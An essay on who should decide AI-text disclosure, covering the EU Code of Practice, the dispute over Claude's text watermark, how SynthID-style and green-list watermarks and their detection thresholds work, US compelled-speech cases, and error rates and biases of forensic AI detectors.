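The main objection to the expert approach is that standards bodies make political decisions and describe them as technical ones. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued this in 2021 in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They expected much of the real rule-making under the Act to happen in CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. The European Parliament would have no veto over the standards, and consumer groups would often lack the money and technical staff to influence them.

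Later evidence supports their concern about who takes part. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half the members it identified on the joint committee writing the Act's standards came from companies or consultancies. A count of members does not show who won the arguments, but the work takes years of meetings, and a small charity, unlike a company, usually cannot pay an employee to attend.

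Both criticisms concern standards for high-risk systems. The EU Code differs from those in that it is free to read, its authors did not represent companies, and the European Commission published minutes and lists of participants from the first meetings. But the Code contains the same kind of value choices. Signatories promise "the best possible balance" between effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability, and these aims can conflict. For example, a more robust detector may find the watermark in a heavily reworded text but also flag more texts by mistake. Someone has to decide how bad each outcome is before measurements can show which balance is best. The Code asks for low error rates but doesn't specify a limit.

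*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a commentary on the second draft, raises the similar problem of how much AI has to contribute before the duty to disclose applies. A detector's estimate of how much of the wording came from a model doesn't settle whether a person who wrote the argument and let AI rephrase it owes readers a notice.

The engineers who apply the Code also mostly work for the companies it binds. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks and detectors with internal benchmarks and industry best practices. They may bring in independent experts and test whether ordinary people understand a detector's results, but neither is required. National authorities can review the test results, though they need enough technical knowledge to challenge them. In practice, leaving disclosure to engineers gives much of the control back to AI companies, which supporters of a public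 decision wanted to avoid.

### How far the legislators' mandate reaches

Defenders of the expert approach reply that elected politicians had already made the value choices. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI text and some publishers to label it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the Code as a way to protect Europeans' "right to know" whether AI made or altered what they read. The six experts only had to find workable ways to meet the Act's requirements, and they stayed within that task by making anything beyond the Act voluntary. Civil society groups could comment on every draft. If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, it could have written common rules itself.

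This answers the charge that unelected experts took over the whole subject. It is also a good defence of decisions such as how to sign metadata, where the aim is clear and the remaining problem is technical. It works less well where the Act names several aims without ranking them. For example, legislators asked for marks that are effective and reliable, and also took cost into account, but those aims don't settle whether to watermark a 120-word review.

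Consultation also does not give the people consulted a share in the decision. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that they had tried to "strike a balance between conflicting views and interests". Legislators also balance interests, but voters can remove them. The AI Office's call for participants had no category for ordinary readers or for people who write with AI in a second language. Civil society groups may have spoken for them, but the nurse did not choose those groups and may never have heard of them.

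Experts could make such choices easier to challenge without giving up their role. For the token threshold, they could publish the miss rate and the effect on writing quality at 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and explain why they preferred one limit. A parliamentary committee or a citizens' panel could disagree with that explanation without designing a watermark. The review due by 2028 would be a good time to do this, because companies should have much better data on short texts by then.

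## The case for leaving it to writers, publishers and readers

Some people would let writers decide what to reveal about their tools, publishers set their own policies, and readers choose whom to trust. They don't want a public vote or a technical body to impose disclosure. They regard the choice of writing tools as private and think readers should judge a text by what it says and who takes responsibility for it. They also object to the state forcing people to publish notices, even if a majority voted for the notices or experts designed them well.

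### Private tools and public texts

Readers don't expect a novelist to disclose using a thesaurus, or a columnist to name the friend who suggested a better ending. The developer James Padolsey applies the same reasoning to machines. People treat a sum the same whether a person or a calculator worked it out, and he sees no principled reason to become suspicious of a tool only once it can write a whole sentence.

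A duty to disclose every use of AI would also produce some odd notices. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) lists the tools that a complete disclosure for that article would include: Apple's speech recognition, two correction features in Microsoft Word, Claude for fact-checking and critique, and Google Gemini for finding references. The author does not think AI wrote any of it. Readers would learn little from the list about whether the article is right, and someone would have to decide which tools count in order to shorten it.

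A reader of the article about lead in the town's water needs to know whether the figures are correct and who will fix them if they are not. The news site is responsible for both, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. EU law partly accepts this reasoning, since it excuses publishers from labelling AI text that they have properly reviewed and take responsibility for. A watermark is also poor evidence of misconduct because, as Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out, good uses of AI leave the same mark as lazy ones.

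The argument is weaker where a text's value depends on who wrote it. Someone reading a restaurant review wants to know whether the reviewer ate there, and a teacher wants to know what the student can do. They may not be able to tell from the text, even if they read it carefully.

### Disclosure without a law

Some disclosure already happens voluntarily. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that LinkedIn is testing a "seems like AI slop" button and that Substack has built in Pangram's forensic detector. A news site could also promise that people write all its articles, and compete for readers who care about that.

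But readers cannot easily check such a promise, so a dishonest site may gain as much from it as an honest one. Supporters can reply that fraud laws already cover false claims, but a prosecutor would still need evidence that AI wrote the articles. Private arrangements can also burden writers. Someone who dislikes watermarks may object even more to a platform judging their prose by its style.

Supporters doubt that a legal duty would work better against dishonest people. On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick argued that the EU's rules would mostly burden those who use AI properly. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, the law professor Lilian Edwards (2026) compares such duties to the failed attempts to make senders label spam. By late August, the developer Guillaume Meyer had released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. But Edwards expects most people never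 to use such a tool, so watermarks should still work in ordinary commercial life. They are therefore more useful for learning how much everyday text involves AI than for catching people determined to cheat.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

These arguments reached a wider audience in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude models launched from 2 August would watermark their text worldwide. On its first help page, the company promised that the mark would not change the "meaning, quality, or readability" of a response, but did not explain how the mark worked. The technology writer John Gruber took the promise literally and guessed that Anthropic would add invisible characters. On 14 August the company explained that the watermark was a pattern in the choice of words.

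Two days later, Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber accepts that a model must trade quality against speed and cost, since all three matter to the user. But a secret key serves somebody else's purpose, and Gruber thinks any such influence corrupts the writing, however slight.

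Others answered that there was no writing to corrupt. Six Colors, a technology site run by a friend of Gruber's, argued that language models only generate text, which is different from writing. Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing* made the same argument. It is a fair argument about a paragraph that a chatbot produced from a one-line request. It doesn't apply to the Polish letter that Claude translated for a nurse, because the nurse wrote the letter and has reason to care how it reads in English.

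### Whether the watermark makes text worse

Gruber describes a watermark that makes the model choose favoured words more often, like the simplified one behind the 200-token calculation. Watermarks of that kind do change how often the model uses particular words. But Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which can work differently, as Dathathri, See and colleagues explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

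Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and", a model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. Without a watermark, the software picks one at random with those odds. In the simplest form of SynthID-Text, it draws two candidates with the same odds, then uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each one a score of 0 or 1. It picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.

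The scores make no difference when both candidates are the same word, which happens 36% of the time with "overcast" and 16% of the time with "grey". In the other 48% of cases the candidates differ, and over many contexts each word wins half the time. "Overcast" therefore appears 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, as it did before.

The key still affects the choice of word at any one point in a text. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the chance of "overcast" rises to 84%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 36%. These shifts cancel out on average but leave a pattern that a detector looks for. The DeepMind team generally used 30 rounds of this contest, which strengthens the pattern without changing the average.

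So Gruber is right that the key sometimes makes the model pass over its most likely word, but an ordinary random number does so just as often. The programmer Sean Goedecke likewise says that the watermark replaces one source of apparent randomness with another. Gruber's claim that a watermark must "by definition" make text worse is therefore wrong for this version. The claim is more accurate for a stronger version, where three or more candidates compete at a time. With three, "overcast" would appear only about 59% of the time. The DeepMind team found that the stronger version is easier to detect but somewhat reduces the quality of the text. Anthropic says that its watermark changes only the source of randomness, which is consistent with the milder version.

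Even the milder version makes separate responses to the same request somewhat less varied, because the same preceding words always lead to the same scores. A writer who asks for ten opening lines may therefore get a narrower choice.

The DeepMind team also tested the milder version on users. It sent a random share of requests to a watermarked Gemini model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, a much smaller Google model, to 3,000 questions asking for simple explanations. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or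 overall quality.

Gruber calls the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data worthless, since nobody would mark an answer down for choosing bananas over pineapple. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* adds that the people judging quality did not care about writing. It cites two answers from the controlled test, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing". The phrases differ in tone, but a model without the watermark could have produced either. The article concedes that its real objection is to AI-generated text altogether.

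The critics are right that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of quality. Most users don't rate most answers, and those who do are probably reacting to whether the answer helped. The trial could detect serious damage but not a slight loss of precision, and the DeepMind team reported no separate result for fiction. Anthropic reports that its own tests found no effect on creativity or readability, but gives no figures. There is therefore good evidence that everyday answers don't get worse, but the case for literary prose rests mostly on the mathematics.

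Gruber also suspects that the trial found no difference because Gemini's prose was already mediocre, so a watermark might do more harm to a better model's writing. It might also do less, because more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves the watermark fewer choices to influence.

Bontcheva thinks that only very short texts suffer, and according to Uuk, Dino Pedreschi agrees. Their view is compatible with the DeepMind results, because a watermark would have to be stronger to be detectable in so few words.

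### Marked without consent

Even if a perfect test showed that the mark did not reduce quality, users could still object that they never agreed to it. The writer M.G. Siegler asked whether the manipulation mattered if nobody noticed it, and answered, "Especially if you don't notice." A customer could likewise object to a tailor who sewed a hidden tag into every coat, even if the coats fitted as well as before.

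Michael Lopp, a Claude subscriber who writes about technology, complained in Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* that no plan, including those for large companies, let customers refuse the watermark. He also listed ordinary tasks that could leave a mark on text, including proofreading, translation and summaries. Anthropic answers that the mark doesn't identify users and that light proofreading may leave too little to detect. That reduces the risk to a writer's reputation but doesn't let the writer refuse the watermark.

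The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka wondered why Anthropic could not apply the watermark only to users in the EU, since it requires no retraining. A company may not know which texts will end up in Europe, so marking text worldwide is an understandable precaution. But OpenAI's EU-only default for ChatGPT suggests that a regional limit was possible.

Letting everyone opt out of the mark would satisfy Lopp but defeat much of its purpose, because people who wanted to pass off AI text as their own would opt out. A company could instead let users switch off the mark only for proofreading. It would then need a reliable way to distinguish proofreading from rewriting, and some users would describe a rewrite as proofreading.

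Edwards thinks that Anthropic made a good-faith effort to comply, and that people who read too much into a watermark have misunderstood it. She advises anyone whose reputation a watermark would ruin not to use Claude. That is reasonable where unmarked alternatives exist. In the EU, the law requires every provider to mark its text, so changing providers helps less, and people can increasingly withhold consent only by not using AI.

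### Compelled notices in American courts

The objection to forced disclosure has a legal basis in the United States, where the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.

The leading example for AI labels is *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to AB 2839, a California law that restricted deceptive AI content about elections and allowed satire only with a notice saying it was manipulated. Christopher Kohls makes political parodies, including a fake campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) found the law unconstitutional. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but held that it had not tried less restrictive means such as fact-checking. The judge also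 wrote that the required notice "would kill the joke", and in many videos it would have filled the whole screen.

The ruling is narrow. AB 2839 covered only "audio or visual media", so the judge did not consider written text, and the order protects only Kohls and the other named plaintiffs. The law also punished deceptive content that might harm a candidate but not content that might help one, a flaw that a general labelling rule could avoid.

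Other cases have not settled the matter for text either. A companion California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label some election content. A judge blocked it in August 2025, a few days before the AB 2839 ruling, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms. He did not rule on the free-speech question. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a judge ruled in September 2026 for a political group accused of breaking a new election law on deepfakes.

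AI companies have had less success against a different kind of disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires them to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. In March 2026 a federal judge denied a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to suspend the law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) describes. The judge warned that xAI might still win later. The company appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the appeals court to uphold the decision.

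The outcome of such cases depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The judge in the xAI case used this test.
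- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome.

An American law that made newspapers label AI-generated articles would probably face strict scrutiny, because news is not commercial speech. A law limited to advertisements or product descriptions would have a better chance of surviving. The closest precedent for written text is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that campaign leaflets must name their author. The Court treated the decision to stay anonymous as part of the author's freedom of speech. A writer could argue that the decision not to disclose using a chatbot deserves similar protection.

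It is harder to predict whether a state could require AI companies to watermark text. Readers see no notice in watermarked text, and a court might treat the watermark as factual information about a commercial product. But if the judges agreed with Gruber that every change of word changes the meaning, they might see the requirement as state interference with a text's content. The state could then cite the DeepMind results, which suggest that the watermark leaves the substance of ordinary answers intact.

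None of this gives Claude's American users a constitutional claim against Anthropic, because the First Amendment binds governments, not private companies. It does not bind the EU either. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects freedom of expression but allows necessary and proportionate limits, so European judges could accept a labelling duty that American judges would reject.

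## Who should choose how often a detector is wrong

The case for a public decision and the case for leaving disclosure to engineers seem compatible, because the public could decide what disclosure should achieve and engineers could find the best way to achieve it. Governments already divide some work this way. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a similar division for democracy in general, in which citizens choose a society's aims and experts work out the means.

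The compromise is most convincing when the aim is precise. Telling engineers to make a detector "accurate" doesn't help them much, because reducing false positives usually means missing more AI text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest a better instruction, which they call a policy cap. A policymaker picks the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, such as 0.5%, and engineers then set each detector to catch as much AI text as it can within that cap. A citizens' panel could choose the cap without knowing how detectors work, and engineers would keep full control of the technique.

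Error rates are a good test of this compromise, because the aim is a single number and the rest looks like mathematics.

### From a secret key to a score

The mathematics is easiest to follow in the "green list" watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It works like the simplified watermark behind the 200-token calculation. While the model writes, software repeats these steps for every token:

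1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the model's whole vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list of equal size.
3. It raises the model's scores for the green tokens, then picks the next token in the usual way.

If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red after "The weather today was cold and", the model becomes more likely to write "grey".

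To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. Someone writing without the key picks a green token about half the time by chance. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives a short weather report with seven pairs of interchangeable words, such as "cup" and "mug", and so 128 possible versions. If a key settled all seven choices, a person without the key would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching them all.

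The detector turns the count into a score:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. An unmarked text should have about T/2 green tokens, and the standard deviation, √(T/4), measures how far the count usually is from T/2. For a text of 200 tokens with 117 green ones, z is 17 divided by 7.07, or about 2.4. The detector flags the text if z reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

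SynthID-Text, on which Anthropic based Claude's watermark, has no green list. The detector that Dathathri and colleagues describe uses the key to recalculate each word's score of 0 or 1 in every round of the contest between candidate words, then averages these scores. Unmarked text should average one half. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on an Oxford research group's blog, gives the matching formula:

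z = (average score − 1/2) / √(1/(4mT))

Here m is the number of rounds. With 30 rounds and 200 tokens, the detector averages 6,000 scores, and only about 1% of unmarked texts would average more than 0.515. Later rounds carry less evidence than early ones, and the DeepMind team found that other ways of combining the scores can work better. But a detector that gives a yes-or-no answer still needs a threshold. Anthropic has not published its threshold or the number of rounds it uses.

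### What a threshold does to 10,000 essays

This example again assumes that 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green, a figure that does not describe any company's product. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a much stronger watermark, which made each green token's odds about seven times higher. Their 200-token texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and a detector with a very strict threshold still caught 98.4% of the texts. But a stronger watermark also interferes more with word choice, which critics of Claude's watermark feared.

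Now imagine 10,000 short essays of 200 tokens each. A chatbot wrote 1,000 of them and left its watermark, and students wrote the other 9,000 without AI. The school can choose any threshold:

| Green tokens needed for a flag | Honest writers accused | Marked essays caught | Marked essays for each honest one, at exactly this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | about 90 | about 690 | about 2 |
| 122 | about 10 | about 415 | about 14 |
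| 127 | about 1 | about 175 | about 107 |
| 129 | fewer than 1 | about 110 | about 240 |

At a threshold of 117, the detector wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked essays and catches about 69% of marked ones. At 129, it wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 but catches about 11%.

The table shows four points on a curve that can be calculated in full, but the calculation doesn't determine which point to choose. The last column shows the tradeoff. Among essays with exactly 117 green tokens, there are about two marked essays for each honest one, so a school that lowers its threshold from 118 to 117 accuses one more honest student for about every two additional cheats it catches. Someone who thinks a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed cheat should set the threshold at 122 instead. The English jurist William Blackstone used the same ratio in the 1760s, when he wrote that it was better for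 ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

Researchers, including the DeepMind team and OpenAI, often report how much a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. This is a convenient way to compare techniques, but it would be a harsh rule for accusing students. In this example, a 1% false positive rate makes sense only for someone who thinks accusing an honest student is less than twice as bad as missing a cheat. Few teachers would say they believe this, but a school that adopted the researchers' figure without thinking would be acting on that belief.

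The best threshold also depends on how common cheating is. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays carried a watermark, a threshold of 117 would flag about 69 of them, along with essays by about 97 honest students. Most of the accused students would be innocent, although the detector had not changed. A national regulator that fixed one threshold for every school would therefore get different results in schools with different rates of cheating.

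Engineers can make the choice much easier. At 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, a threshold of 564 is as strict as 129 was for the short essays, yet the detector catches about 99% of marked texts. A school can then avoid nearly all false accusations and still catch nearly everyone who submits unaltered output, which leaves little to argue about. These two goals conflict most for short texts, such as reviews, letters and exam answers, and for longer ones that someone has heavily edited.

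### What the calculation leaves out

These false positive rates rest on the assumption that chance decides whether each token in a human-written text is green. Repetition can break this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 20 times gains 20 green tokens, although chance decided the color only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that such repetition could cause a detector to flag human-written text, and recommend that the detector count each repeated phrase only once. Before publishing a calculated false positive rate, a provider therefore also has to run the detector on a large amount of real human writing.

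An accuser can also be wrong about who wrote a text even when the detector correctly finds a watermark, as could happen with the nurse's translated letter. Raising the threshold would do little to prevent this, because a long translation may carry as strong a watermark as a text that Claude wrote from scratch.

### Rudner's argument about accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science argued about this problem long before there were AI detectors. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner reasoned that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, people would rightly demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a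 batch of belt buckles is not defective.

Rudner's argument applies well to the hypothesis "this essay carries a watermark". An engineer who sets the detector to answer yes at 117 green tokens has decided that a 1% risk of wrongly flagging an honest essay is acceptable. Nothing in the engineer's training supports choosing that risk over a smaller one. If Rudner is right, every yes-or-no detector reflects somebody's judgement about the harm of mistakes, even if nobody discussed it.

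The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether that is probable enough for their purposes. Jeffrey pointed out that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children, so no single standard of proof suits both.

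This reply suits detectors in one important way, because their users have very different amounts at stake. A researcher estimating how much of the web AI wrote can tolerate many individual mistakes by subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the total. An editor who suspects that AI wrote a letter can phone the sender. A university might expel a student over a detector's result. A threshold strict enough for the university would be needlessly strict for the researcher.

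Jeffrey's approach also turns a judgement about harm into a rule. If a false accusation is R times as bad as a miss, a school should accuse a student only when the probability that the essay is marked exceeds R/(1 + R), which is about 91% for R = 10 and about 99% for R = 100. An engineer can supply the probability without knowing R.

### Whether engineers can report only a probability

The engineer can't report a single probability that an essay is marked without guessing how many students at the school cheat. With the assumed 60% mark, a count of exactly 117 green tokens is about 17 times as likely in a marked essay as in an unmarked one. The probability that an essay with this count is marked is about 14% if one essay in a hundred carries a mark, 65% if one in ten does, and 94% if half do.

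An engineer could avoid the guess by reporting only the strength of the evidence, here the factor of 17. Forensic scientists often do this in court with DNA evidence. But the factor still depends on how strong a mark the engineer expects. If the chatbot's texts normally landed on green 80% of the time, as the texts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' study roughly did, a count of 117 would be strong evidence that the essay was not an unaltered AI text. It might still be an AI text that a student had heavily edited. The engineer must therefore decide what sort of cheating to test for before calculating the factor.

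Rudner had anticipated part of this difficulty, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 65% has still accepted the hypothesis that 65% is the right figure. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas made a more practical argument, that scientists make uncertain choices throughout their work and many of these affect which mistakes become more likely. Her main example was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Before anyone could calculate a cancer rate, pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver samples showed tumours, and different experts later reached different counts from the same slides. Counting more of the borderline cases as tumours made false alarms more likely and misses less likely.

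In a later book, Douglas accepted using values to judge whether uncertain evidence is sufficient, but rejected using them in place of evidence. By that standard, a company may not understate its detector's error rate to help sales. But when the technical evidence doesn't settle whether a lightly edited AI text belongs among its test cases, the company should consider who would suffer from each possible mistake.

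The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the older ideal against this argument. He thinks scientists can avoid most such judgements by hedging, for instance by reporting a range wide enough that nobody could reasonably doubt it. A provider could say that its detector wrongly flags between 0.2% and 2% of texts, depending on the kind of writing. This would be more honest than a single figure and would show users where the uncertainty lies. A range works less well when somebody has to act, because a school would treat a student very differently at 0.2% than at 2%.

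So reporting a probability moves most of the choice from the engineer to the school or editor. This can be an improvement, since a school knows its students and can hear their side. But a school without a policy leaves the choice to individual teachers, and one teacher might ignore a score that another treats as proof. People also misread the scores. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that users often interpret a forensic detector's probability score as its degree of certainty, which can be misleading.

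The detector that Google published for SynthID-Text can report that a text is watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain, according to Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*. The third result protects writers in borderline cases, and the DeepMind team showed that a detector can keep its error rates low on the remaining texts if it gives no verdict on the hardest ones. But whoever runs the detector then has to set two thresholds instead of one. A school must also decide in advance what "uncertain" means for a student, or teachers may treat it as weak evidence that the student used AI.

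### "Low error rates" in the EU Code

The EU Code could have settled some of this by specifying an error rate, but its measure on reliability instead requires signatories to show "low error rates" on a variety of samples. The samples must include both the company's own marked output and other content, and must exclude, as far as possible, data the company used to develop its system. Companies must also report how accuracy varies with a text's length and subject. These are good instructions for measuring a detector's errors, but they let each company choose its own balance between false alarms and missed AI text.

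The Code's glossary makes the requirement less clear. It defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated, which covers false positives but not misses. Read literally, this definition would let a company reach a very low error rate by setting the threshold so high that the detector caught almost nothing. An authority could object to such a threshold because the Code also requires detectors to find marks accurately in unaltered content, but the authority would have no agreed miss rate to cite.

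There are reasonable arguments against setting a limit on error rates in the Code. Error rates depend so much on length and subject that a company could meet almost any limit by testing on easy texts. When Bontcheva and colleagues finished the Code in June 2026, no recognised benchmarks existed, so companies have to rely on their own tests for now. A limit of 1% might also have encouraged schools to consider 1% safe. To deal with unreliable results, the drafters instead let providers restrict who may use their text detectors.

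These arguments are not reasons to keep the test results from the public. The Code requires signatories to show their documentation to the authorities on request, but not to publish it. OpenAI has published some results for its watermark. Anthropic warns on its help page that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", but gives no error rate there. A fact-checker with access to Claude's detector therefore knows that it can be wrong, but not how often.

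Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm that Claude's text has a watermark at all, without the key or the detector. In the test, Claude copied a string of digits and then chose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If a key and the preceding tokens influence each choice, the preferred word should change with the digits. The published version of this test detected no watermark in ten set-ups, although Anthropic had stated that the model was watermarked. A redesigned test with 40-digit numbers did find a shift in Claude Fable 5.1 and none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked.

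Even then, Desyatirikov had to call the result inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some numbers more often than others, which broke a condition the plan had set in advance. A different model with no watermark showed a shift of about the same size. When Anthropic later watermarked the two comparison models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. If it takes this much work to find out whether a watermark exists, nobody outside the company can measure how often its detector is wrong.

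The policy cap would be a natural fix. The Code could require every provider to publish its miss rate at several fixed false positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, for texts of several lengths. Engineers would still choose the technique, but schools, newspapers and parliaments could see how much AI text they would miss at each level of protection for honest writers. Jabarian and Imas similarly suggest regular public audits of forensic detectors, modelled on the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

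### How accurate forensic detectors have become

Forensic detectors have the same two error rates and also need a threshold. But no formula predicts how often they flag human writing, because they compare a text's style with examples of human and AI prose. The only way to find out is to test them on texts known to be written by people.

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one older open-source program, RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. They then had four AI models write a passage to match each one. Every detector gives a passage a score from 0 to 1, and with a threshold of 0.5 the results were as follows:

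| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

A miss rate means nothing by itself, because a detector that flags nearly everything, as RoBERTa does, will miss very little. OriginalityAI's miss rate depended heavily on the threshold. It missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 at this setting, but under 5% in every genre when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre. In return, it wrongly flagged up to 2.2% of human-written reviews.

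The test also included AI passages rewritten by StealthGPT, a tool for avoiding detection. GPTZero missed about half or more of these passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of them. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words.

Pangram's results are impressive, but it could still make mistakes despite the 0% rate in the table. When a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 1,992 texts that is 0.15%, or 15 false accusations in 10,000. Jabarian and Imas also report results for a cap of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to show that any detector would stay within that cap on new texts. Showing that would take about 30,000 human-written texts with no false flags.

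*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that real applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any flag was almost certainly wrong. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but both also have a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly AI-written. When the researchers counted that label as evidence of AI use, Pangram's false positive rate became much higher. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they also accepted less confident results.

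This is close to Douglas's problem of the borderline tumours. A university must decide whether "mixed" counts as AI use before it can say how often the detector is wrong. That depends partly on whether the university objects to some help from AI or only to essays that AI wrote entirely. The researchers could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had really used AI. For the same reason, most schools can't count the essays their detectors miss, though they can look for false positives in old essays.

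The best forensic detectors may now make fewer mistakes on ordinary unedited text than some watermark detectors. For example, OpenAI's watermark detector missed short watermarked passages much more often than Pangram's forensic detector missed AI text, although the two tests used different texts. There are still reasons for the EU Code's caution about forensic detection. A forensic detector's accuracy can change with each new AI model, and Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing race between detectors and the tools that evade them. Average results can also hide large differences between groups of writers.

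### Writers whom the average hides

The best-known evidence of such differences comes from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays, and nearly 98% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors rarely misjudged essays by native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

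This probably happened because many of these detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each word is according to a language model. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so essays they write without AI can have low perplexity too.

The 2023 figures describe old products and should not serve as estimates for current ones. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin has an interest in that result, but it is plausible because short texts give any detector less evidence. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found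 that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the pattern in English. A detector that relied on predictability would therefore be less likely to flag the non-native writers.

It is also hard to show that second-language writing itself causes the errors. Non-native researchers may work in different fields or follow different conventions, and a detector could be reacting to those. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares original academic texts with edited versions, so the author and content stay the same while the English changes. This is a better design than comparing two groups of different writers. Similarly careful studies would help with autistic writers, for whom there are anecdotes of false accusations but far less research.

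Watermarks have an advantage here, because whether a person's word is green depends on a secret key and chance. A student with simple English should therefore be no more likely to be falsely flagged than a novelist. Learners may still be flagged more often if the detector counts every occurrence of a word or phrase, because they tend to repeat themselves more and repetition can mislead such a detector. Providers could test for this, but the Code does not require them to report error rates for different groups of writers.

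A false flag from a forensic detector is also hard to dispute. Plagiarism software can show the source that a student copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. A forensic detector usually gives only a verdict and a score, so a wrongly flagged student can't point to a mistake in the evidence and has to prove innocence some other way, for example with early drafts.

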